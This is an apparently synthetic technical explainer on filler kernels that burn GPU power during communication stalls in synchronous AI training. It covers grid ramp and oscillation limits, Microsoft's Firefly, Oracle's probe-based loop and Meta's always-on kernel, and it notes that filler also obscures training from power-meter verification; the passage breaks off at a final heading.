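# Filler kernels that burn power during communication stalls in synchronous AI training

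## Why power falls when training chips wait for one another

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which most developers train large AI models. A filler kernel, or filler, does arithmetic whose result nobody uses. Operators of large AI clusters run filler to keep the power draw steady during the short gaps in which a training job leaves its GPUs with little to compute.

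The gaps come from synchronous training, in which every GPU must finish and share its part of the current step before any GPU starts the next. Tens of thousands of GPUs therefore pause computing together, and the site's power draw drops and recovers about once a second. Power companies have begun to limit such swings, and filler is one way for an operator to stay within the limits. Filler also has a side effect that matters for AI governance, because it flattens the swings that otherwise let an outsider recognise training with only a meter on a power cable.

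### One iteration of training

A training job consists of many thousands of iterations, each of which takes the model through one small batch of data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the steps in an iteration. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its own share of the batch through the model's layers and produces predictions. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, which give the direction and size of the correction to each of the model's parameters. The GPUs have processed different data, so their gradients differ, but all copies of the model must stay identical. The GPUs therefore perform an all-reduce, which sums or averages the gradients across the whole job and leaves each GPU with the same result. Each GPU updates its parameters with that result,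 and the next iteration begins.

The all-reduce is the best-known form of collective communication, an exchange in which all the chips in a job, or in a group within it, take part. Training also involves other collective exchanges because large models do not fit on one GPU and engineers split them in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, for example, several GPUs share the matrix multiplications of each layer and have to combine their partial results every time.

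Most of an iteration is computation. *Chopper* (2025), a paper on a GPU profiling tool, found that the backward pass takes the most time, followed by the forward pass, while the update takes very little. Matrix multiplications fill about 60% of the two passes. They run on the tensor cores, the GPU units built for that operation, which draw much of the chip's power. Communication's share of the iteration varies much more. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports production measurements for five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of iteration time for one model and up to 55% for another. These figures include any communication that runs while the GPU is also computing, so they give only an upper limit on idle time.

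### Why overlap does not remove the stall

GPUs can reduce idle time by exchanging gradients while they compute. The backward pass produces the last layer's gradients first, so the GPUs can start exchanging those while still working on earlier layers. Well-engineered jobs do this. But the first layer's gradients appear only when the backward pass ends, leaving no computation in that iteration to overlap with their exchange. The next forward pass cannot start until the parameters are updated. Choukse and colleagues acknowledge that overlap reduces idle time but find that most jobs of this kind still have a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration. Asynchronous methods, which let GPUs continue with slightly old parameters, would avoid this step, but with some loss of accuracy and less reliable convergence.

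A faster network would shorten the exchange, but part of the stall has nothing to do with the network. No GPU can complete a collective until every GPU has contributed its data, so the early ones wait for the last. If GPU *i* enters the exchange at time *t*ᵢ, its wait is

τᵢ = maxⱼ *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ,

and bandwidth appears nowhere in the expression. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026), in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, measured this wait over roughly 300,000 collectives while fine-tuning four language models. GPUs of the same type, doing equal work inside one server, reached the same collective hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. In an 8-GPU server the wait could consume nearly 40% of the time spent on tensor-parallel communication. The slowest GPU changed from one collective to the next, which rules out a single defective chip. Devraj and colleagues trace 78% of the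 wait to matrix multiplications that take slightly different times on different GPUs, and they suspect the chips' automatic clock adjustment. Fixing the clocks at one speed reduced the wait without removing it, and slowed training by up to 14%.

Those waits are far too short to explain a dip on a site power meter that takes one reading per second, and the experiments mostly used four or eight GPUs. But in large jobs, too, the GPUs must wait for the last one to arrive. The statistical model in the same paper predicts that the wait grows at least logarithmically with the number of GPUs, and a version fitted on 4 GPUs predicted the variation in a 128-GPU job. Applying the model to tens of thousands of GPUs is extrapolation, though Meta's experience is consistent with it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports that a single slow GPU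 can hold back thousands of others.

Together these leave a communication stall in each iteration, a period in which a GPU waits for an exchange and has little to compute. Other interruptions last longer or come less regularly:

- **Checkpoints.** The job periodically saves the state of the model to storage so that it can resume after a failure, and the tensor cores have little to do meanwhile.
- **Faults.** If one GPU or network link fails in the middle of a collective, the rule about the last arrival applies without limit, and everyone waits until the software gives up and restarts the job from the last checkpoint.
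- **Slow collectives.** Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, report that network trouble in very large clusters can stretch an all-reduce to a few seconds.
- **The end of a run**, when the whole cluster may have nothing to do.

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Stanford design for a battery-backed rack power supply, reports that such events occur every few minutes, often without warning. Estimates of how long a checkpoint lasts vary; SemiAnalysis gives a few milliseconds. The power trace in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), recorded during the training of fairly small models, drops visibly at checkpoints and stays level between them. Either overlap with computation hid most of the ordinary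 exchanges between chips, or the recording was too coarse to show them.

### How far the power falls

During the forward and backward passes, the tensor cores run at or near full use, and a GPU draws close to its thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that the chip and its cooling are designed for. Moving data between machines takes little arithmetic, and Choukse and colleagues report that a GPU's draw can come close to idle while GPUs exchange data. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, similarly reports that available power limits arithmetic-heavy operations but typically does not limit communication.

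*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) lists a TDP of 700 W and an idle draw of about 100 W for the H100, an earlier NVIDIA GPU. Jensen and colleagues write that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, or 700 W and 140 W per GPU. This 80% drop happens within milliseconds.

The drops in power on individual chips add up because the job is synchronous. An ordinary cloud data centre runs a very large number of unrelated tasks, so their rises and falls in power mostly cancel out. In a training cluster, the rises and falls nearly coincide. Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks on different GPUs were some milliseconds apart even in synchronous training, but a dip lasts much longer than that. In the power model in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker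 and Graham, 2026), the low phase takes 20–45% of each iteration, or 200 to 450 milliseconds when an iteration lasts one second. Offsets of a few milliseconds would make the start and end of such a dip more gradual without changing its depth.

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper describes tens of thousands of GPUs raising or lowering their power draw at the same moment, because all were waiting for a checkpoint or a collective operation, or because the job was starting or stopping. This caused instant fluctuations on the order of tens of megawatts, which Meta called an ongoing challenge for larger models. Jensen and colleagues cite Llama 3 as an example of their 50,000-GPU job, but SemiAnalysis puts Meta's cluster at 24,000 H100s, which at 560 W per GPU gives a swing of about 13 MW. SemiAnalysis also reports that engineers, "out of desperation", added a switch to the training framework PyTorch that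 generated dummy work, an early form of filler.

An 80% fall is probably near the upper end of what happens in each iteration. Chaudhary and colleagues, whose calculations assume a clean drop from TDP to idle, note that real swings are smaller because a communicating GPU draws more power than an idle one and because iterations vary in length. Kimpson and colleagues use a model, with parameters from an earlier grid study, in which a training run's power falls in the low phase by an average of only 30% of its peak. For fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, the figure is 80%. This gap may reflect real differences between jobs, since a job that overlaps communication with computation well has shallower dips, but few open measurements exist to test this. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open dataset of GPU power over time, covers fine-tuning and inference but leaves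 training across several machines to future work.

The timing of the dips also varies. In many jobs, power dips about once a second, and Kimpson and colleagues let the rate range from 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Choukse and colleagues report rates from once a second or faster to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In the trace that Jensen and colleagues replayed on their prototype, the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart.

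### What grid operators object to

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at all times. If demand changes faster than the generators can follow, voltage and frequency leave their narrow permitted ranges, which can damage equipment. According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10–20 MW per minute, so it would need about one and a half to three minutes to follow the 28 MW swing in their example. The cluster makes that change in milliseconds and reverses it a fraction of a second later.

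Repeated power swings can also excite resonances in the grid. Power systems have natural frequencies at which they oscillate, and modest swings repeated at one of these frequencies can build into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues group these resonances by frequency. Below about 1 Hz, whole regions of a grid oscillate against each other over long transmission lines. Between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring generators oscillate against each other. From about 7 Hz upward, the resonances are in turbine shafts, which can twist until the metal fatigues. Choukse and colleagues found that the power variation of a large production job was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which covers much of the first range and all of the second.

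Such oscillations can travel far. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida produced a swing of about 200 MW at 0.25 Hz, which reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. Jensen and colleagues write that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away, but Choukse and colleagues write that it caused no serious disruption. Chaudhary and colleagues calculated how a training job could affect a standard ten-generator test grid with a natural frequency of 0.6 Hz. With light damping, a job whose 1.67-second iterations exactly matched that frequency could use at most 66,900 GPUs before grid frequency deviated by more than 0.05 Hz. Changing the iteration time by less than a second cut the deviation by a factor of 7.4. The calculation assumes the idealised swing from TDP to idle, so it is conservative.

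Grid companies have responded with three kinds of limits. A ramp-rate limit caps how fast the load may change, or |d*P*/d*t*| ≤ β, where *P* is the site's power. A short-term range limit caps how far the load may move within a few seconds. The third kind limits oscillation at critical frequencies by requiring each frequency component *S*(*f*) of the power signal in a given band to stay below some value α. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026), a proposal from the California grid operator, lists several companies' rules alongside its own.

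| Grid company or operator | Ramp rate | Short-term range | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO, California (proposed) | 20 MW/min, averaged over 10 minutes | to be determined | to be determined |
| ERCOT, Texas | 20 MW/min | 10 MW over 5 s (proposed) | none listed |
| Southern Company | 20 MW/min | 10 MW over 4–6 s | separate limits for several bands between 0.1 and 55 Hz |
| ATC, upper Midwest | 30 MW/min for changes above 50 MW | 25 MW over 5 s | case-by-case study |
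| LIPA, Long Island | none listed | none listed | 10 MW at 0.1–5 Hz, 3.5 MW at 5–55 Hz |

The second and third kinds of limit constrain training the most. A dip that recovers within a second barely moves a ten-minute average, so a job could swing by 28 MW all day and still satisfy a California-style ramp limit, but it would break every short-term limit in the table. CAISO recognises this gap and says that separate requirements may follow for faster variations.

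Federal-level action in the United States is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, sent grid companies an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). In it, NERC lists AI training among the loads of concern and asks planners to collect each facility's expected ramp rates and study the stability of their systems. The alert is not a binding standard and carries no penalties for companies that fail to act. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to large, sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds".

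### Inference, and the outsider who wants to tell it from training

The same GPUs can also run finished models for users (inference). A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, and its speed is limited by how fast the GPU can compute. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its speed is usually limited by how fast the GPU can fetch data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the main memory beside the processor. According to SemiAnalysis, GPUs run at maximum power in prefill and often below 50% in decode.

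Inference power therefore also rises and falls, but without a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues explain that serving software adds and removes requests at every decoding step, so the steps vary in length and content, and prefills begin whenever users send prompts. Their inference model is synthetic, and they chose its amplitudes themselves. SemiAnalysis points out that the largest inference systems, like training, have some communication stalls because they spread one model over many machines.

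The contrast matters to anyone who wants to check what a cluster is doing. An international agreement that restricted large training runs would need an outside verifier to check the operator, the party that runs the chips. The operator would declare the chips' workload, say inference only, and the verifier would look for signs of something else. Kimpson and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the site is running the declared inference or that it is training instead.

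One possible source of evidence is the GPU's performance counters, which record activity such as how long a unit was busy or how many bytes it moved. According to Choukse and colleagues, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs provide power and activity readings at intervals of 1 to 100 milliseconds, and they regard the 100-millisecond readings as reliable. These readings reveal a lot about a workload, but they come from hardware the operator controls. A power meter clamped to a supply cable does not depend on the operator's honesty. Kimpson and colleagues expect a realistic meter to measure a rack or a whole site and take around ten readings a second, which is enough to detect a power cycle that repeats once per second.

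Filler kernels flatten this rhythm by burning power during the dips. An operator can have a good reason to run them, since the local grid company may require a flat load. A verifier who finds a flat power trace therefore needs to establish what evidence the filler leaves in the site's energy use, the chips' temperature and counters, and any remaining variation in the power signal. The verifier also needs to establish whether a training run with its dips filled in could pass for inference.

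## Filler that starts when a sensor sees the chip go quiet

To fill a dip, an operator has to start filler soon after the training job leaves a GPU with little to compute, and stop it as soon as the job needs the GPU again. One way to do this is to run a small control program beside the training job. The program repeats four steps:

1. Measure how busy the GPU is.
2. Launch filler if activity has fallen below a set level.
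3. Keep measuring, to find out when training resumes.
4. Yield, which means stopping or shrinking the filler so that training gets the GPU back.

Small kernels are easy to launch and stop, but measuring the chip's activity is harder. A late reading is of little use, and a GPU running filler looks busy whether or not training has resumed.

Engineers at Microsoft and Oracle have each described such a loop. Choukse and colleagues present Microsoft's version, Firefly, in their paper on power stabilization. *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft's announcement about its Fairwater data centres, lists software that adds "supplementary workloads during periods of reduced activity" among the measures the company has developed against power swings. This software is probably Firefly or something closely related.

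### Why the communication library is a poor trigger

In a training job, the communication library handles every exchange between GPUs. It could launch filler when an exchange begins and stop it when the exchange ends, which would require no sensor.

Choukse and colleagues rejected that design because a GPU's power falls when its compute kernels end, not when a communication kernel starts. In a job that overlaps communication with computation, the exchange can start long before the compute kernels end, and filler launched then would compete with training while the power draw is still high. The library makes no call when the last compute kernels finish. A library hook would also miss the dips at checkpoints, when no collective has begun.

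Meta considered putting the trigger elsewhere in the training software, but Ardestani and colleagues report that this would have required substantial changes to PyTorch. Meta also considered triggering filler from power readings, but found its monitoring too slow to start and stop the filler in time. It chose a kernel that runs continuously instead.

### How fast the sensor has to be

Choukse and colleagues chose to trigger filler from measured activity, so how often they measure matters. The GPU readings they consider reliable arrive every 100 milliseconds. The grid company specification they give as an example limits oscillations between 0.1 and 20 Hz. At 20 Hz a cycle lasts 50 milliseconds, so filler would have to start every 50 milliseconds, but two cycles would pass between readings. If each reading is an average over the 100 milliseconds, the readings won't show the swing, even though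 it still reaches the grid.

The 20 Hz figure is the top of the specified range. The production job that the same paper analyses varied mostly between 0.2 and 3 Hz, but readings every 100 milliseconds are too slow for that job too. If the loop reacts after a delay *d* and the stall lasts *D*, the loop leaves *d*/*D* of the stall unfilled. The shortest stalls in the power model by Kimpson and colleagues last 200 milliseconds. A delay of 100 milliseconds would leave half of such a stall unfilled, and the same delay when the stall ends would keep filler on the GPU for 100 milliseconds after training resumes. A delay of 5 milliseconds would leave 2.5% unfilled. At 20 Hz, if the low phase takes half of each cycle, it lasts 25 milliseconds, so a 5-millisecond delay would leave 20% unfilled.

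Meters further from the chip are even slower. Jensen and colleagues write that rack telemetry can take up to a second to detect a change in power, by which time a 200-millisecond stall has ended.

Very fast readings can trigger filler at the wrong time. In *PACER*, Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of an AMD MI300X GPU during language-model inference. The power looked steady when averaged over 50 milliseconds, but at intervals of about 1 millisecond it swung repeatedly above TDP. Machine-learning kernels typically last from a few hundred microseconds to a few milliseconds, and neighbouring kernels can differ widely in how much arithmetic they do. A loop that reacted to every quiet millisecond would therefore launch filler during the computation phase, in gaps where training will use the GPU again almost at once. The measurements cover inference, but training also consists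 of many short kernels, so a filler loop probably faces the same difficulty. Smoothing the readings somewhat avoids these false starts but makes the loop react more slowly.

### Firefly

Firefly processes readings from a GPU's block-activity counters about once a millisecond. A block is a group of threads that the GPU assigns to one of its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the hundred or so units that execute kernels, so the counters indicate how much of the chip has work. When block activity drops below a preset level, Firefly launches a series of matrix multiplications and scales them to the power required. Choukse and colleagues report that Firefly could raise a GPU's power draw to 100% of TDP.

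Firefly's designers considered filling the gaps with a useful low-priority job. Because its results would be worth keeping, the software would have to save and restore the job's state at each interruption, which would delay the filling and slow the training job. Firefly instead runs matrix multiplications that it can discard at any time, so they stop faster, but the energy they use is wasted. The same filler can help with ramp-rate limits at the start and end of a run if the operator raises or lowers it gradually or staggers it across the GPUs.

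#### Sharing the GPU

Firefly and the training job are separate processes, and a GPU does not normally run two processes at once. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* that each process normally has its own context, which holds its memory allocations, kernels and queues of work. The GPU switches between contexts and runs kernels from only one at a time, so filler would block training for the length of every turn it took.

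Firefly avoids this with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). Under MPS, a server process gathers the work of several client processes into one shared context, so the GPU can run their kernels at the same time. Filler can therefore start without a context switch, and training can resume before the last filler kernel finishes.

However, MPS does not guarantee that training runs first. An operator can give the filler a lower priority, but NVIDIA's documentation page *When to Use MPS* describes priority levels as performance hints that don't guarantee execution order. The operator can also cap the share of the GPU's threads that filler may use, but this doesn't reserve any of the GPU for training, and kernels from both processes may still run on the same SM.

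Dividing the SMs between the processes also leaves some competition between them. *UniPipe* (2026), which describes a system for inference and fine-tuning on one GPU, compared its single-context design with several MPS splits between the two workloads. UniPipe missed fewer deadlines than every split, by up to about 18%. The paper attributes this to competition between the two processes for the GPU's main memory and for the launch path, by which new kernels reach the chip. Filler that computes on data held inside the SMs would put little load on main memory, but it would still use the launch path.

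#### Knowing when to yield

Once filler is running, the activity counters read high even if training is still waiting. NVIDIA's counters do not separate activity by process, and under MPS the standard monitoring tools attribute all client activity to the MPS server. Firefly therefore has to pause its filler periodically and read the counters again. If activity stays high during the pause, training has resumed; otherwise, the filler can continue.

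Choukse and colleagues do not publish the interval between pauses. A shorter interval reduces the time that filler overlaps with resumed training, but leaves more time unfilled. If filler pauses for *r* milliseconds every *T* milliseconds, training that resumes at a random moment shares the GPU with filler for about *T*/2 milliseconds on average, and the pauses leave a fraction *r*/*T* of the filling time empty. With *r* = 1, pausing every 10 milliseconds gives an average overlap of about 5 milliseconds and leaves 10% of the time unfilled, while pausing every 50 milliseconds gives an overlap of about 25 milliseconds and leaves 2% unfilled.

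A large job waits for its slowest GPU. If thousands of GPUs pause their filler at unrelated times, some will have just restarted it when training resumes, so the overlap that delays the job is close to *T* rather than the average of *T*/2. For a one-second iteration with one stall and *T* = 50 milliseconds, the slowdown could approach 5% if training made no progress during the overlap. Operators could reduce this by pausing the filler on all GPUs together, but the site's power would then dip slightly at each pause.

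The measured slowdown with MPS was below 5%. Choukse and colleagues do not report which model they trained or how many GPUs they used for this test, so the figure is hard to extend to a job on tens of thousands of GPUs.

Besides the slowdown, reading and processing the counters every millisecond took up a considerable number of CPU cores and some of the bandwidth between the CPUs and the GPUs. The authors expect this to become a larger problem as training jobs require more CPU work. Cloud customers also tend to control their GPUs directly, so a cloud provider needs a customer's cooperation to run Firefly with their job. The provider and customer may also have to retune the filler when the training workload changes.

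### Oracle's probe

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, an undated engineering post, also describes running small matrix multiplications as filler in a second process under MPS. Its loop uses a different sensor and can detect whether training has resumed without pausing the filler.

The usual source of readings would be NVML, NVIDIA's standard software interface for power, temperature, clocks and utilization. NVML readings can be tens of milliseconds apart, which Oracle considers too slow. Its program instead launches a probe, a kernel that does almost nothing, in a low-priority queue and times it from launch to completion. On an idle GPU the probe runs almost immediately. On a busy GPU it waits behind other kernels. Oracle calls the averaged result Average Elapsed Time (AET), and compares it with two thresholds:

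| AET | What Oracle infers | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | The GPU is idle | Inject filler |
| Between the thresholds | The GPU is in use | Hold steady |
| Above both thresholds | Training and filler are competing | Yield at once |

The middle zone presumably covers both training alone and filler alone, and holding steady is the right action in either case. When training resumes while filler is still running, the probe has to wait behind both sets of kernels, and AET rises into the top zone. The program can therefore detect the return of training without counting each process's activity. But if training resumed with light kernels that barely delayed the probe, AET might stay in the middle zone and filler would keep running.

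#### How quickly the loop reacts

A single probe gives a noisy result, so the program combines many into one sample. In Oracle's example a sample consists of 100 probes, and an AET of about 20 microseconds already indicates competition. Waiting much longer for a probe would not change the decision, so the program gives up on any probe after 25 microseconds. Even on a fully occupied GPU, a sample then takes at most

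100 × 25 µs = 2.5 ms.

Oracle writes that a change in either direction shows up within about two samples, which gives a reaction time of about 5 milliseconds.

That figure depends on the settings. Oracle's cleanest plot uses 150 probes per sample, so two samples would take up to 7.5 milliseconds with the same cap. The cap may also have to be higher in practice, because the post reports elsewhere that an undisturbed probe takes tens of microseconds. With 100 probes per sample and a cap of 50 microseconds, two samples would take up to 10 milliseconds.

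The program also smooths the samples with an exponential moving average over roughly five samples. In the usual form of this average, each new sample has a weight of one third, so after *k* samples the average has covered 1 − (2/3)ᵏ of the distance to its new level, or 56% after two samples and 70% after three. The average therefore reaches the threshold within two samples only if the threshold is at most about halfway from the old level to the new one.

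The GPU must also finish the filler kernels it has already started, which is why Oracle prefers short ones. But even a total delay of 10 milliseconds would leave only 5% of a 200-millisecond stall unfilled and add at most 1% to a one-second iteration with one stall. The difference between 5 and 10 milliseconds matters little for the slow power swings of most large jobs, but it would matter a great deal at 20 Hz, where a full cycle lasts only 50 milliseconds.

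#### What disturbs the reading

Driver overhead, traffic between the CPU and GPU, and interruptions of the CPU thread that launches the probes can all change AET, not just competition for the GPU. Oracle gives each GPU its own small, high-priority CPU thread, because a thread that served too many GPUs would fall behind. If the probes run back to back and each is capped at 25 microseconds, each thread launches at least 40,000 kernels a second, so the sensor makes heavy use of the launch path.

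An idle GPU may lower its clock, which slows the probe even though nothing is competing with it. The GPU can then look busy just when it needs filler. Oracle describes its correction as "dividing AET by GPU clock frequency", but this is probably a slip. A lower clock makes the elapsed time longer, so dividing by the lower frequency would enlarge the error. Multiplying by the frequency would cancel it, at least for the part of the delay that depends on the GPU's clock.

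AET does not measure power, and two kernels that delay the probe by the same amount can draw very different power. Oracle therefore uses AET to decide when to start and stop the filler, then checks the resulting power with slower direct readings.

The published evidence for the whole system consists of plots, which show power staying relatively stable as filler turns on and off during a synthetic workload that alternates between computing and idling. Oracle reports minimal performance degradation, but it publishes no table of training throughput with and without filler, so its loop can't be compared directly with Firefly. Oracle warns that even a 5% slowdown may be too much for a run that lasts hundreds of days. On a 200-day run, it would add ten days.

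### How failures appear

A late start appears in the power trace as a brief drop at the beginning of each stall, before the filler takes over. If the loop fails completely, the whole swing returns. Jensen and colleagues' main objection to software filler is that when detection or control fails, the transient reaches the electrical system upstream because there is no hardware in between. They were proposing a battery-backed alternative, but the objection is sound. A fault on a few GPUs would hardly change the power of a large site, but a bad configuration copied to every machine would affect all of them in the same iteration.

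A **late yield** is harder to see in the power trace because the GPU draws high power with either workload. It shows up as longer iterations and, in Oracle's loop, as AET that stays above the upper threshold. The filler takes SM time from the training kernels, and its power use probably slows them too. GPUs lower their clocks to stay within their power limit, as Jain and colleagues describe, so filler can slow training even on SMs where it isn't running.

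Rare delays are enough to slow a large job. Suppose each of 50,000 GPUs yielded late, independently of the others, in one iteration per 100,000. At least one GPU would be late in about 39% of iterations (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰), and all the others would wait for it. A test on one server could easily miss the problem.

**Drifting thresholds** can keep filler from starting or make it yield late. Oracle found that suitable AET thresholds depend on the GPU model, driver and firmware versions, MPS settings and clock behaviour, so it calibrates them for each machine or hardware type. If a driver update slowed every probe, an idle GPU could land in the middle zone, and filler would never start. If the update made probes faster, competition could go undetected, and filler would yield late. A change in the training job can have similar effects on Firefly, whose trigger is a preset activity level. In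 a later summary of their work, Choukse and colleagues note that software filler requires thorough calibration and continued monitoring.

The most serious fault is a filler crash. MPS clients share a context, so a fatal GPU error in the filler can also end the training process. In a November 2025 server log from a Thor, an NVIDIA chip for robots and vehicles, one of two clients hit a fatal error and the server listed both for termination within the same millisecond. The log was posted in the NVIDIA forum thread *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*.

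MPS reports the error to each affected client without identifying the client that caused it. The operator would see the training process fail and would have to check the MPS server's log, which identifies the responsible process if the error was a memory fault. The error also reaches every GPU that shares a client with the GPU where it occurred. If a single filler process served all eight GPUs in a server, one error could stop training on all eight. Separate filler processes would limit the direct damage, but the job would still stop because it would be missing a GPU.

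Even if the filler on each GPU crashed only once in ten years, a job on 50,000 GPUs would fail about 14 times a day and restart from its last checkpoint each time. NVIDIA also warns that killing an MPS client while it has unfinished GPU work can leave the server and the other clients hung or corrupted, so to yield safely, a filler process should stop launching kernels and stay alive.

Choukse and colleagues list separate failure domains as a desirable improvement, and Liu and colleagues have built a partial solution. They modified NVIDIA's open-source driver module so that it redirects a faulty memory access to a dummy page and ends only the process responsible. They cite a study of more than 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours in which memory faults made up 94% of all GPU faults. For faults inside the SMs, which closed NVIDIA firmware handles, they keep a standby process ready with access to the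 same GPU memory. In one case study, switching to the standby process restored full throughput in 355 milliseconds. They tested inference and small training workloads but no power filler.

NVIDIA has since added fault isolation to MPS itself, starting with driver version r610, but only between fixed partitions of the SMs, which suits filler poorly. On recent data-centre GPUs the smallest partition is 8 SMs, about 6% of the 130 SMs in NVIDIA's example GPU. Training would lose those 8 SMs for the whole run, and that percentage is larger than Firefly's entire reported slowdown. During a stall, the filler could run only on those 8 SMs, so it would raise the power draw only slightly.

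## Filler that runs continuously, on a schedule or in firmware

Firefly and Oracle's program both have to detect each stall within a few milliseconds. An operator can avoid the need for detection by running the filler continuously, starting it at points set in advance in the training code, or having the GPU's firmware keep power draw up.

### Meta's always-on kernel

At the 150 MW site that Ardestani and colleagues describe, Meta leaves filler running throughout a training job. Turning it on only when needed would have required either changes to PyTorch or faster power readings than Meta had. Each rack's power supplies produce a reading every 100 milliseconds but average the readings over one second, and Meta's monitoring system collects that average only every few seconds.

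The filler is a kernel that continuously issues tensor-core instructions. It generates its input numbers in the registers, the small stores inside each SM that hold the values instructions operate on. It never uses the L2 cache (on-chip memory that all the SMs share) or HBM, so it takes no memory bandwidth from training, though it still takes tensor-core time and power. Engineers set its strength by choosing how many warps, or groups of 32 threads that run in step, it runs on each SM.

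The kernel also times its own tensor-core instructions to detect competition from training. If they take longer than a threshold that Meta calibrated beforehand, training is probably competing for the same tensor cores, so the filler stops running on that SM. Oracle's probe also uses delay as a sign of competition, but a CPU thread has to launch and time every probe, while Meta's kernel is already running on the GPU and needs no repeated launches. It can also withdraw from the SMs that training has reclaimed and continue on the others. Ardestani and colleagues do not explain how the kernel returns to an SM it has left, which determines how quickly it can fill the next stall.

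The reported slowdown is under 3%, for an unnamed model and an unstated number of GPUs. Setting one environment variable turns on the whole feature, so the training team doesn't have to change its code. Meta may still have to recalibrate the threshold after a driver update or a change in clock behaviour, as Oracle does with its own.

The kernel draws nearly 800 W on a GB200. Meta lets these GPUs draw up to 1,020 W, below their 1,200 W maximum. If a GPU drew 1,020 W while computing and 800 W while stalled, its power would still drop by 220 W, or 22%. Across 83,000 GPUs that is about 18 MW, compared with 68 MW if each GPU's power dropped by 80%. The real drop may be smaller, because the exchange uses some power and a GPU may not reach its limit while computing. But an 18 MW drop would exceed the 10 MW limit that Southern Company sets for changes over a few seconds and that ERCOT has proposed.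 Ardestani and colleagues describe their goal as reducing the swings to a safe level, not removing them.

Always-on filler may also trigger Meta's power capping sooner. A program called Dimmer averages the load on each power distribution device over seven seconds and lowers the GPUs' power limits when that average approaches 97% of the device's capacity. For example, a GPU that draws 1,020 W for 70% of each iteration and 204 W for the rest would average 775 W. Filling the dips to 800 W would raise the average to 954 W. On a device with little spare capacity, Dimmer would then lower the power limits sooner and slow the job. Ardestani and colleagues don't discuss this interaction, and it is unclear whether their 3% includes it.

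### The evidence for "completely mitigated"

Ardestani and colleagues plot the power of a region-scale training cluster and write in the caption that, with the smoother, training-related pulses are "completely mitigated". They don't say which meter recorded the data or over what time it averaged. A meter that averages over one second cannot register a power cycle that lasts exactly one second, because every reading covers one whole cycle. In general, averaging over *T* seconds multiplies the amplitude of an oscillation at frequency *f* by

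|sin(π*fT*)| / (π*fT*).

With *T* = 1 second, 94% of an oscillation remains at 0.2 Hz, 64% at 0.5 Hz, none at 1 Hz and 21% at 1.5 Hz. Most of the power oscillations from training that worry grid companies are in this range.

At the site, Meta gets the one-second averages from the rack power supplies and measures groups of racks with sensors on the power panels. It also connected an oscilloscope to a rack's input to check these readings, but considers that setup too intrusive to use across the site. The oscilloscope could have shown whether sub-second dips remained in that rack, but a plot of a whole region more likely came from the power supplies or the panel sensors. If the plot's points were three seconds apart, the interval at which Meta polls its most critical equipment, the plot could not have captured any cycle shorter than six seconds.

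The caption is therefore fairly strong evidence, but only about slow pulses, such as those from long checkpoints or a collective that hangs for several seconds. Even a slow meter would show a 22% drop that lasted several seconds. If no such drop appeared, the GPUs were probably computing at well below 1,020 W. Whether the once-a-second swing also disappeared will be unknown until Meta publishes a faster recording.

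### The PyTorch power-plant setting

Stories about filler at Meta are more than a year older than this account. They concern the PyTorch switch for dummy work, usually written as PYTORCH_NO_POWERPLANT_BLOWUP. The earliest known version is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, from February 2025. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Meta had accidentally released an operator in PyTorch's public code that made GPUs "compute fake numbers" while they exchanged weights. In a June article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues printed the setting in lower case, followed by "=1", and did not link to any code. Patel co-wrote that article, so the two accounts are not independent.

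No primary source for the setting has turned up. It is missing from PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables*, an official list for version 2.6. That is only weak evidence that the setting never existed, because PyTorch documents other variables elsewhere and might never have documented one released by accident. The passage on power swings in Meta's Llama 3 paper describes the problem but no remedy. Ardestani and colleagues mention an environment variable but do not name it.

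Patel's description is also hard to reconcile with Meta's later paper. An operator that runs during the exchange of weights is triggered by an event, the approach that Ardestani and colleagues rejected. Meta may have tried a small version and abandoned it, or Patel may have loosely described a different mechanism. The story is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without the code or a statement from Meta.

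### Burns at scheduled moments

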